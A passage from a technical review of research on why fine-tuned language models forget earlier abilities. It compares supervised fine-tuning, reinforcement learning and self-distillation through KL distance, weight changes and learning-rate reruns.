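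Shenfeld and colleagues got the smaller distance without a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues tested whether the penalty matters for forgetting by setting its coefficient $\beta$ to zero in their GRPO runs. The balance of gains and drops stayed about the same for all models and tasks except Llama models trained on IFEval.

That exception may be related to the reward. IFEval checks requirements such as length or format, which a reply can meet while getting worse in every other respect. An accuracy reward alone then does little to preserve the rest of the reply, so a penalty matters more. However, this wouldn't explain why Qwen models did well without the penalty on the same task, and Chen and colleagues don't offer a reason.

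They also compared GRPO with a version of REINFORCE that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage estimate. The results are in the middle column of the table of gains and drops. REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO, and a model that learns little has less chance to forget. On Llama's Countdown run, for instance, REINFORCE gained only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so its lack of forgetting there is weak evidence.

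Qwen's Countdown runs allow a fairer comparison with SFT. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points and lost none, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2, so the advantage estimate isn't needed to avoid forgetting. It may still help a little, because on IFEval Llama gained almost the same with REINFORCE as with GRPO but lost 7.7 points to forgetting rather than 3.4.

### Reward variance as a rival explanation

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed this to the size of the updates. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven visual question-answering tasks, one after another. By the end, scores had fallen below each task's best by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder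 version of MMLU, the SFT model fell from 47.5% to 30.6%, while the GRPO model rose slightly to 48.3%.

SFT learned some tasks much better than GRPO. On questions about pathology images, SFT finished at 62.2% and GRPO at 41.3%, up from 21.8% before training. SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore come from how strongly each method trained the model.

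Lai and colleagues define the "forgetting risk" of an update $g$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(g)=g^\top F g$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for the old tasks. The risk is high if the update changes parameters to which the old answers are sensitive. Their theorem relates the average risk of a reinforcement-learning update to that of an SFT update on the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big]=\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}})+\mathcal{E}$$

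For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance is $J(1-J)$, where $J$ is the success rate. It is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. SFT keeps training even on prompts where this variance is zero.

The variance appears because a policy-gradient update is an SFT update on the sampled answer, multiplied by the advantage $A$. Its risk is therefore multiplied by $A^2$, and the average of $A^2$ is the variance of the reward. The remaining term, $\mathcal{E}$, contains every difference in risk between the sampled answers and the demonstration. Lai and colleagues say this term is small when the model is reasonably accurate, but it would also contain any effect of unfamiliar demonstrations.

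The quadratic-equation example illustrates how much that term matters. The squared length of the push on the four logits serves as a simple stand-in for risk. An SFT update has a risk of 0.55 on the common answer A and 1.25 on the rare answer C, while a policy-gradient update on one sampled answer has an average risk of 0.15. Multiplying the SFT risks by the variance, 0.24, gives 0.13 for A and 0.30 for C. Scaling by the variance alone therefore comes close to the policy-gradient risk when the model might have written the demonstration itself, but gives twice that risk when the demonstration is unfamiliar.

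The theorem also describes GRPO poorly. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, this division makes the squared advantages average 1, regardless of the rewards' variance. By this account, GRPO should forget considerably more than RLOO, a similar method without the division. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the two methods forgot nearly the same amount, 2.3 points for GRPO and 2.1 for RLOO.

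Shenfeld and colleagues cited their four-way test in reply to a slightly different claim, that learning from negative examples protects old abilities. The test also counts against the reward-variance explanation. Because 1–0 REINFORCE subtracts no baseline, its average squared weight equals the success rate. At 90% success this is 0.9, compared with 0.09 when the baseline is subtracted, yet models trained with 1–0 REINFORCE forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO. Chen and colleagues interpreted Lai and colleagues as crediting a particular advantage estimate, and cited the REINFORCE results in reply.

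The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* gives a "selective update mechanism" as the explanation and no longer mentions reward variance.

The experiments also suggest that training on samples from the current model doesn't guarantee preserving general abilities. ReMax, another on-policy method, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro when the model reasoned before answering, even with a KL penalty.

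Removing GRPO's KL penalty only slightly lowered average accuracy on the seven tasks, from 60.0% to 59.5%. But training became unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. When the resulting model reasoned before answering, it also scored 12.4 points below the base model on POPE, which tests whether a model describes objects that aren't in the picture. A KL penalty may matter more in a long sequence of tasks than in a single short run.

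Another of their tests counts against the idea that many correct solutions explain the difference. When GRPO trained the model to answer directly, without written reasoning, it still averaged 59.4%, against 54.0% for SFT. Direct answers to these questions are usually a word or two, so there are far fewer ways to be right. If on-policy training helped only by choosing a nearby solution from many, most of its advantage should have disappeared. However, GRPO learned less than SFT on some tasks, including pathology, and this may account for part of the result, since a model that stops short of perfect accuracy can stay closer to the base model by learning less.

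### Distance in weights

KL measures how far a model's outputs move. Researchers have also compared how far its weights move, and by that measure the difference between the methods at first looked even larger.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its original weights after more than 8,000 training steps. The changed weights were spread through almost all the layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues retrained two models and let only those weights change, they got nearly the same models as when they trained all the weights.

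A KL penalty barely affected how many weights changed. In their own GRPO runs, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Whether the training answers resembled the model's own mattered more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unfamiliar to the model, and 81.4% when the model had already trained on similar ones. In the four-way test, too, the source of the answers mattered more than the type of loss.

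However, weights appear "unchanged" partly because these models store them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the values it can store are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move by about 0.00006 before the stored number changes. The optimiser typically moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so changing the stored number takes about 60 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of 0.000001, and about six at 0.00001.

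Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically, but the sparsity disappeared. Small updates had been reaching all the weights, but rounding had hidden them. Mukherjee and colleagues had also counted any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. When they lowered that threshold a thousandfold, the share of unchanged weights fell from 80.8% to 52.5% in one model trained with PPO, another policy-gradient method. In the GRPO version of DeepSeekMath, it barely changed, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

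Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Widely used training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small steps in a consistent direction add up to a visible change. They repeated the comparison with a stricter test that counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits are identical. SFT still left only 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged.

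Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning makes its larger updates in particular parts of the network, and that rounding then hides the small updates elsewhere. Five training runs from the same base model, with different data and methods, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one group of weights in a middle layer, the average overlap was 0.58, against 0.43 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning also mostly avoided the directions in which each weight matrix has its strongest effect, whereas SFT changed them. The pattern depended on the base model. When the researchers rotated its weight matrices without changing its outputs, the overlap vanished.

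They agree with Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity is superficial. Raising the learning rate made most of it disappear. Two later studies of efficient weight transmission during training support this. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), about 99% of the stored 16-bit weights stayed the same between transmissions, even though the underlying 32-bit update could be nearly dense. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity to rounding combined with the low learning rates that reinforcement learning needs. In its GRPO runs, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, and most updates below that rate were too small to change a stored weight.

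Most of the published models in these comparisons differ in learning rate, data and training length as well as in method, so the counts of unchanged weights can't isolate the effect of on-policy training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, made a more controlled comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning, using the same learning rate and amount of data for both. They measured the straight-line distance between the weights before and after training, rather than counting unchanged weights. SFT moved the weights much farther than reinforcement learning in every layer.

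Much of SFT's extra movement seems to have been unnecessary for the task. Yuan and colleagues randomly undid half of each model's weight changes after training. The SFT model's average score on six reasoning tests fell by 0.9 points, from 29.3% to 28.4%, while the reinforcement-learning model's fell by 5.6 points, from 35.5% to 29.9%. The reinforcement-learning model's smaller changes contributed more to what it had learned, which is consistent with a method that changes little beyond what the reward requires. But straight-line distance can't replace a KL measurement, because it treats all weights alike when some affect the model's answers far more than others.

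## Does the difference survive a change of learning rate?

Yuan and colleagues gave SFT and reinforcement learning the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Several other comparisons used different rates. Lai and colleagues, for example, used a rate ten times as high for SFT as for GRPO. If a high rate causes forgetting regardless of the training data, some of the forgetting in those SFT models comes from the rate rather than from who wrote the answers.

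Joshi and colleagues tested this by repeating earlier SFT experiments with gentler settings. They changed only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples used in each update.

### The reruns

In one experiment, SFT caused much less forgetting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. The experiment trained Qwen 2.5 7B to call software tools, a task the original study had used to show the advantage of self-distillation fine-tuning, which is on-policy. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, SFT raised tool-use accuracy from 41.2% to 67.4% but lost 10.7 points on six benchmarks of earlier abilities. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, it lost only 1.4 points on those benchmarks. Tool-use accuracy was 1.03 points lower than with the first setting, a difference of one question on the 97-question test.

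Self-distillation lost 0.6 points on the same benchmarks, so it beat SFT by about 10 points at the aggressive SFT setting and by less than 1 at the gentle one. The self-distillation run that Joshi and colleagues believe matches the published result used the lower learning rate.

They also repeated four of the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on five other tasks, in percentage points. The first SFT column uses the settings from the original training script, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.00005 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller one.

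| Model and new task | SFT, original script | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

On MMLU with the larger Llama, the gentler SFT run learned as much as GRPO and lost nothing, even though GRPO had no KL penalty in that comparison. Across all four rows, the average gains are nearly equal: 15.6 points for the original SFT settings, 15.3 for the gentler ones and 15.9 for GRPO. The average drops, in the same order, are 25.9, 1.9 and 0.9 points. Learning rate and batch size therefore account for about 24 of the 25 points separating the original SFT drop from GRPO's.

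GRPO still has a small advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model. The comparison may also favor SFT slightly, because Joshi and colleagues looked for SFT settings that preserved earlier abilities but ran GRPO at only one setting.

The original SFT runs on the larger models probably used a learning rate of 0.00005, the rate in Chen and colleagues' released script, rather than the 0.000005 their appendix lists for models of this size. Training at the script's rate reproduced the severe forgetting they reported, while a run at 0.000005, with a smaller batch, lost only 1.6 points on IFEval.

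Joshi and colleagues left Countdown out of the reruns because its released SFT demonstrations contain no written reasoning. Countdown is the number puzzle on which GRPO had its largest advantage and SFT had its largest KL distance. The missing reasoning may also explain why SFT did so badly on it, since the demonstrations taught models to answer without working anything out.

### Does a low rate cost accuracy?

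Chen and colleagues had considered this objection. They trained Self-SFT models at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, for two or ten passes through the data. The lower rate caused less forgetting, but even after ten passes the model was less accurate on the new task than at the higher rate. They concluded that SFT typically needs a high learning rate to perform well.

The ten passes may have been too few. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models at many rates until each reached the same loss on new text. At low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the low rate was a tenth of the default, but the longer run had only five times as many steps. By that rule, the low-rate model needed ten times as many steps, or about twenty passes.

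Joshi and colleagues got more steps by shrinking the batch. On MMLU, they cut the learning rate to a fifth, but reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 gave eight times as many steps in the same two passes, so the product of learning rate and steps rose by a factor of 1.6. For the larger model on IFEval, the product fell to 0.4 of its original value, and this run lost the most accuracy, 4.4 points. The rule comes from models with 6 million parameters, so it is only a rough guide here. Also, one study used the base model's own answers as demonstrations for these tests, while the other used a larger model's.

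A low learning rate can still leave a model worse at the new task. In the chemistry experiments of Joshi and colleagues, a third pass at a low rate helped only a little and didn't match the best results at higher rates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained models on medical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches. A rate of 0.000001 usually preserved far more general ability than much higher rates and roughly matched their accuracy. But in a few cases accuracy was noticeably lower, and in others the models still lost some general ability.

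### Tuning for retention as well as accuracy

Developers normally choose training settings by accuracy on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that this practice leads to the severe forgetting seen in SFT results, because settings with nearly equal accuracy on the new task can cause very different amounts of forgetting. They instead chose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on earlier tasks, with equal weight.

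They compared SFT with self-distillation on three tasks: chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. They chose from 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, and from 42 combinations for self-distillation because it has one more setting. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop over nine categories of earlier ability.

| New task | SFT, 7B | Self-distillation, 7B | SFT, 14B | Self-distillation, 14B |
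|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

On chemistry and tool use, neither method is clearly better. On the bar exam, self-distillation learned more than SFT at both model sizes and lost less of the model's earlier ability. After bar-exam training, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model lost 19 points on mathematics and the self-distilled model lost 2, but both lost about 23 points on following instructions.

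The bar-exam gap is even larger under a strict limit on forgetting. Among settings where the 7-billion-parameter model loses no more than 3 points on earlier tasks, the best SFT setting gains 7.3 points on the bar exam and the best self-distillation setting gains 18.5. The small dataset may be part of the reason. Two passes over its 1,501 examples in batches of 16 give about 190 updates, compared with about 330 for chemistry and 510 for tool use, so a low learning rate has few updates in which to change the model. But self-distillation did better with the same number of passes, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

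Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates than SFT. On all three tasks, the learning rate had to rise further to take its loss on earlier tasks from over 2 points to over 12. Even at higher rates, it lost less than SFT. A developer who guesses the learning rate therefore risks losing less performance on earlier tasks with the on-policy method, though training takes about 1.9 times as much compute.

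Self-distillation still needs tuning. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings by chemistry accuracy alone, SFT gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 on earlier tasks, where self-distillation lost another 3.2. When they chose settings by bar exam accuracy alone, self-distillation gained another 0.1 points on the exam and lost another 3.1 on earlier tasks.

Testing nine categories after every run takes a lot of compute, but three of them, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, were enough to pick the same settings on all three tasks. A simple search also worked fairly well. It starts with the smallest batch, lowers the learning rate if the model loses more than 2 points on earlier tasks, and raises it otherwise. This took four SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. For the bar exam, it found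 a setting that was 2.7 points worse than the best on the combined score.

Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and three measures of how far the weights had moved. None of these distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others. This is another reason to doubt weight distance as a substitute for KL, though they didn't try KL itself.

The models may have kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing an acceptable response. At the highest learning rate, scores on tasks that require a written response fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8.

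### Separating the source of the answers from the learning rate

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change several things at once. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) uses distillation to change them one at a time. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. Either model can write the answers on which the two are compared, and everything else can stay the same.

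The students were Llama models with 1 billion parameters. Their teachers had 8 billion parameters and had already learned the task, which was medical questions, science questions or Countdown. Piskorz and colleagues varied three things:

- whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers
- whether the loss at each token was the forward KL to the target, $D(\pi_T\|\pi)$, or the reverse KL to the target, $D(\pi\|\pi_T)$, where $\pi_T$ is the teacher
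- whether the learning rate was 0.00001 or 0.00005

Each combination was trained for 150 steps with three random seeds, and forgetting was measured on seven other benchmarks. The ranges below cover all four combinations of answer source and KL direction.

| Learning rate | Change on earlier benchmarks | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | at most 1.3 points | 85.3–89.6% |
| 0.00005 | drops of 11.2 to 14.0 points | 51.9–60.0% |

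At a given learning rate, training on the student's answers and training on the teacher's caused about the same amount of forgetting. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every rate. The best average accuracy on the new tasks was also about the same, 72% with the student's answers and 73% with the teacher's.

The published models in the earlier dispute over sparse weight changes differed in learning rate as well as method. The second column of results shows that, with matched rates, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as on-policy training did in every comparison. This supports the view that the low learning rates of reinforcement learning produce much of the sparsity.

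The direction of the KL loss mattered mainly for learning the new task. With forward KL to the teacher, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% for both sources and both rates. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and at the lower rate students learned much better from their own answers. The gradients explain why. For token $v$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit is

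$$\pi(v)-\pi_T(v)\quad\text{(forward KL)}$$

$$\pi(v)\left[\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_T(v)}-D(\pi\|\pi_T)\right]\quad\text{(reverse KL)}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9, and the student gives it 0.001. Forward KL raises the student's logit for that token by 0.899 times the learning rate. Reverse KL raises it by only 0.009 times the learning rate, because its gradient is multiplied by the student's probability for the token. Reverse KL therefore does little to raise the probability of a token the student almost never produces. The logarithm in reverse KL can also become very large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher, which makes training unstable.

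On-policy answers did help students solve harder puzzles. Among students trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, those trained on their own answers scored 10 to 15% higher on puzzles with four, with either direction of KL. The advantage didn't reliably last once Piskorz and colleagues trained the students further with reinforcement learning.

The learning rate still had the largest effect on forgetting in three further tests: one removed the limit on gradient size, one estimated KL from single sampled tokens, and one used mathematics problems with answers of around 600 tokens. In the mathematics test, the average score on other benchmarks stayed near 41.4% at the low learning rate and fell to between 33.7% and 35.9% at the high one. On-policy training with reverse KL had the best mathematics score, but each condition had only one run.

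### Which claims this refutes

The distillation results contradict the claim that a model forgets less simply because it writes its own training answers. Chen and colleagues named on-policy data as the main reason reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities, but when Piskorz and colleagues changed only the source of the answers, they found little of the expected benefit.

The experiment doesn't contradict the argument about nearby solutions, because distillation has only one solution. Both KL losses reach zero only where the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a student that can match the teacher everywhere ends up at the same policy no matter which model wrote the answers. In the quadratic-equation example, if the teacher always completes the square, the student ends 3.00 nats from the base model either way. A reward of 0 or 1, by contrast, doesn't determine how the model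 divides probability among correct answers, and this freedom might let reinforcement learning stay close to the base model. The argument therefore predicts that the source of the answers has no lasting effect in distillation, which is roughly what the experiment found.

In a smaller experiment from the same study, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish and checked which language the student used after training. The student switched almost entirely to Spanish under three of the four combinations of answer source and KL direction, but with on-policy answers and reverse KL it mostly kept writing in English. They suggest that once the student has begun in English, the teacher also gives English continuations a high probability, so the student can match it without switching languages. If so, the student had a little more freedom here than in the main experiments, because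 it could match the teacher on most tokens in either language, and on-policy training kept it closer to its starting point. One experiment on language choice is weak evidence, but it fits the original argument better than the main results do.

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Piskorz and colleagues report the KL divergence between their trained models and the base model. They show that SFT can avoid most forgetting, but not that it stays close to the base model in KL. The SFT model might answer the new task's prompts very differently from the base model and still behave the same on other prompts.

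The reruns weaken one piece of evidence about KL distance. Chen and colleagues reported the largest KL gap between SFT and GRPO models, but they trained those SFT models at a learning rate of 0.0001. In the reruns, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost over 20 points on earlier tasks at that rate, and cutting the rate to a fifth removed most of the drop. The KL gap might also shrink at the lower rate, but checking this would require new runs.

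This criticism applies less to the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, because they used more than one SFT learning rate. Lin and colleagues still list it among studies whose reports of severe forgetting may be partly due to overly aggressive training.

The two groups' chemistry results may not conflict. Both used questions from the same collection. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT models with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost earlier abilities as their chemistry accuracy rose. Joshi and colleagues found settings for models of both sizes that gave large gains in chemistry with losses of only about 1.4 points elsewhere, but they also saw losses grow quickly when they pursued the last few points of accuracy. Both sets of results are compatible with a curve in which earlier abilities stay nearly flat at first and then fall steeply as chemistry accuracy rises. Joshi and colleagues didn't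 run GRPO on chemistry, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning gets past the steep part with smaller losses.

### Why a high learning rate causes forgetting

In the four-answer example, the learning rate hardly affects how far SFT moves from the base model. Suppose SFT trains on a teacher that always completes the square. With infinitely small steps, the model reaches 92% accuracy at a distance of 1.85 nats from the base. With a learning rate of 1, it reaches that accuracy in five steps, at 1.84 nats. The example has only one prompt and a separate logit for every answer, so the harm from a high rate probably comes from something it leaves out. The most obvious candidate is that a real network uses the same parameters for many prompts.

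Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters on dialogues at different learning rates and compared the results at equal training loss. Models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. Their internal representations had also rotated farther from those of the base model, and most of the difference appeared early in training.

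To find the cause, Rofin and colleagues measured what happened partway through individual updates. As a step got longer, the representations rotated in proportion to its length, but each additional bit of length lowered the loss by less. Large steps therefore changed the representations more for the same progress on the new task. For example, suppose a step of length $a$ rotates the representations by $a$ and lowers the loss by $a-a^2/2$. A step of 0.1 then rotates them by 1.05 units for each unit of improvement, while a step of 1 rotates them by 2, almost twice as much.

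Whether a step is too large depends on the base model. In a sharp region, where the loss curves steeply, even a moderate step can overshoot. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the noise. Sharpness rose when developers lowered the learning rate near the end of pretraining, and models from that stage forgot more when fine-tuned at a high learning rate. They describe this evidence as correlational, but it suggests that the same fine-tuning settings can be safe for one base model and harmful for another.

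A second explanation for forgetting is that the model has too little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish. The model pretrained on less text learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The other had little capacity left, and improved at Spanish only by losing English. But limited capacity can't explain the reruns, because the same model forgot at one learning rate and not at another. Greater size didn't prevent forgetting either, since Joshi and colleagues still saw it at high learning rates with 14 billion parameters.

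Marek and colleagues also found that models with spare capacity could learn quickly at high learning rates and forget little if training penalised changes in their predictions. The penalty was applied on ordinary text written by the base model, which amounts to penalising the forward KL from the base, $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$. The harm from large steps evidently depends on the loss having no term that preserves the old behaviour.

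Lin and colleagues offer an explanation that involves the demonstrations as well. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement on the new task and $\lambda$ the size of each update to the model's distribution. Under their assumptions, the loss on earlier data is at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so the bound allows some forgetting even at a very low rate. The constants are larger if updates on improbable tokens are larger. A related result says that, for a fixed tolerance of forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per demonstration that the model considers unlikely. Four times as many such tokens halve the safe step size.

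Their product-matching experiment fits this. When the demonstrations included reasoning, a learning rate of 0.000001 gave the best balance. When the demonstrations contained only the final label, which meant fewer unlikely tokens, 0.000005 worked about as well.

The same reasoning could explain why self-distillation tolerates higher learning rates than SFT. Its targets come from a copy of the model being trained, so they should contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability. In the study by Piskorz and colleagues, the targets always came from a separate teacher. When the student wrote the answers, the text before each token changed, but the teacher's target for the next token could still be one the student gave low probability. Lin and colleagues proved their bounds for SFT and didn't test on-policy methods, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the protection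 at high learning rates comes from targets to which the model already assigns high probability, and an off-policy dataset could also provide those.

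## Can supervised fine-tuning be made to stay as close?

The obvious way to get answers to which the base model already assigns high probability is to sample them from that model. Self-SFT does this and trains on the correct ones, so its target is the KL-minimal solution. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs (passes through the data), but the trained models ended far from the base and forgot a lot. Each cell below gives $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ in nats, followed by the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

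| Model | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |

GRPO cost the same models at most 1.6 points, and Self-SFT moved them roughly 7 to 26 times as far as GRPO did.

In the digit-parity experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, SFT on KL-minimal labels forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

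The KL figures suggest that Self-SFT missed its target. Suppose a model reached the KL-minimal solution except for a 1% error rate, and also kept the base model's proportions among wrong answers. Its $D(\pi_0\|\pi)$ could not exceed $\ln 100=4.6$ nats on any prompt, and would be smaller with more errors. Five of the six distances in the table are more than five times that. (GRPO's distances on Countdown also exceed 4.6 nats, so it didn't reach the nearest solution there either.)

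### Why the model misses the target

In the four-answer example, SFT benefits from training on old samples from the base model, though people often suspect that such samples go stale as the model changes. The base model's correct answers always pull A, B and C towards the ratio 8:3:1, so if one batch happens to contain too many A's, later batches correct the error. SFT on these answers ends at the nearest solution, 0.51 nats from the base. Policy gradient samples from the current model, so later batches don't correct such an error, and it ends 0.92 nats away. But the example assumes unlimited samples and a separate logit for every answer.

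Five samples per prompt are far from unlimited. Suppose all five are correct and different, and each has a surprisal of 67 nats, like the 300-token demonstration earlier. The entropy of a file with five equally frequent answers is only $\ln 5=1.6$ nats, so a model that memorised the file would be about 65 nats from the base on that prompt, even though the base model wrote every word. With unlimited samples, the entropy would grow until it cancelled nearly all of the surprisal. By contrast, a digit label has only five correct values, and the network sees many similar images, so it can learn the proportions from a few draws per image.

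Two epochs usually aren't enough for a model to memorise its training answers, but repetition moves it towards doing so. In the first epoch every answer is new, and the updates point on average towards the KL-minimal solution. From the second epoch on, they point towards the particular answers in the file. But repetition probably isn't the main cause. Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting begin early in their SFT runs and concluded that stopping sooner would not have prevented it, although their demonstrations came from outside the model.

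Small batches add random drift. If a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the average change to every logit is zero. But a batch of eight answers may contain five A's instead of the average 3.2, which raises A's logit by 0.225 times the learning rate. Of the two methods, only Self-SFT tends to correct such errors, because it trains on a fixed set of answers. The drift should therefore harm on-policy training more, unless the on-policy method uses larger batches or smaller steps.

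Step size is the most likely explanation, since Self-SFT forgot less at a tenth of its default learning rate. Joshi and colleagues repeated the GRPO runs with settings as close to the originals as they could establish, including a learning rate of 0.000005, a twentieth of the Self-SFT default. They did not rerun Self-SFT with the gentler settings that worked for ordinary SFT, so it is unclear how much of the puzzle would remain after tuning.

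### Sampling once, every epoch or every step

Chen and colleagues also tried Iterative-SFT, in which the current model writes new answers at the start of each epoch. They tested it on IFEval and MMLU with Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and ran enough rounds for it to match or exceed the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's answers. It caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO.

They conclude that approximately on-policy data can be enough. But Iterative-SFT differs from Self-SFT in two ways, because each new round uses both a newer model and new answers. A control in which the base model writes fresh answers for every epoch would separate the two effects. If that also prevented forgetting, the benefit would come from not repeating answers, and using a newer model to write them would matter little.

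At the other extreme, 1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled afresh at every step. It caused as little forgetting as GRPO in the four-way test. Shenfeld and colleagues used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning, within the range they used for SFT, so a lower rate probably doesn't explain this result. But their reinforcement-learning batches had 64 answers to each of eight prompts, and 64 answers represent the model's distribution much better than five do.

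SFT can also use answers that another model wrote during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues saved the answers from a GRPO run and used SFT to train a new copy of the base model on them. The new copy gained slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot only slightly more. It hadn't written these answers, so a model evidently doesn't have to produce its own training data to keep its abilities. Chen and colleagues don't explain why these answers worked so much better than the base model's own.

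In the digit-parity task, Shenfeld and colleagues took labels from a finished reinforcement-learning model. SFT on those labels matched the teacher on both the new and the old task, within noise. They infer that forgetting depends on the final distribution, regardless of how training reaches it. That fits a small network with ten outputs, but Self-SFT is a reason not to extend the inference to language models, where training on a good target doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it. The method also requires a reinforcement-learning run first.

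### Self-distillation fine-tuning

All the methods so far need a way to recognise correct answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, needs demonstrations instead. It uses two copies of the model. The student sees only the prompt $x$, and the teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration $c$. Each training step has four parts:

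1. The student writes an answer.
2. Both copies compute next-token probabilities at every position of that answer.
3. The student's weights move so that its probabilities come closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights $\phi$ move slightly towards the student's weights $\theta$, by the rule $\phi\leftarrow\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\phi$.

This gives far more detailed feedback than a reward for the whole answer. As *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines, 2025) points out, a score of zero shows that the student's answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was.

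The published objective uses the reverse KL to the teacher, $D(\pi\|\pi_T)$. According to Joshi and colleagues, however, the SDFT researchers later clarified that their experiments used the forward KL at each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,c,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

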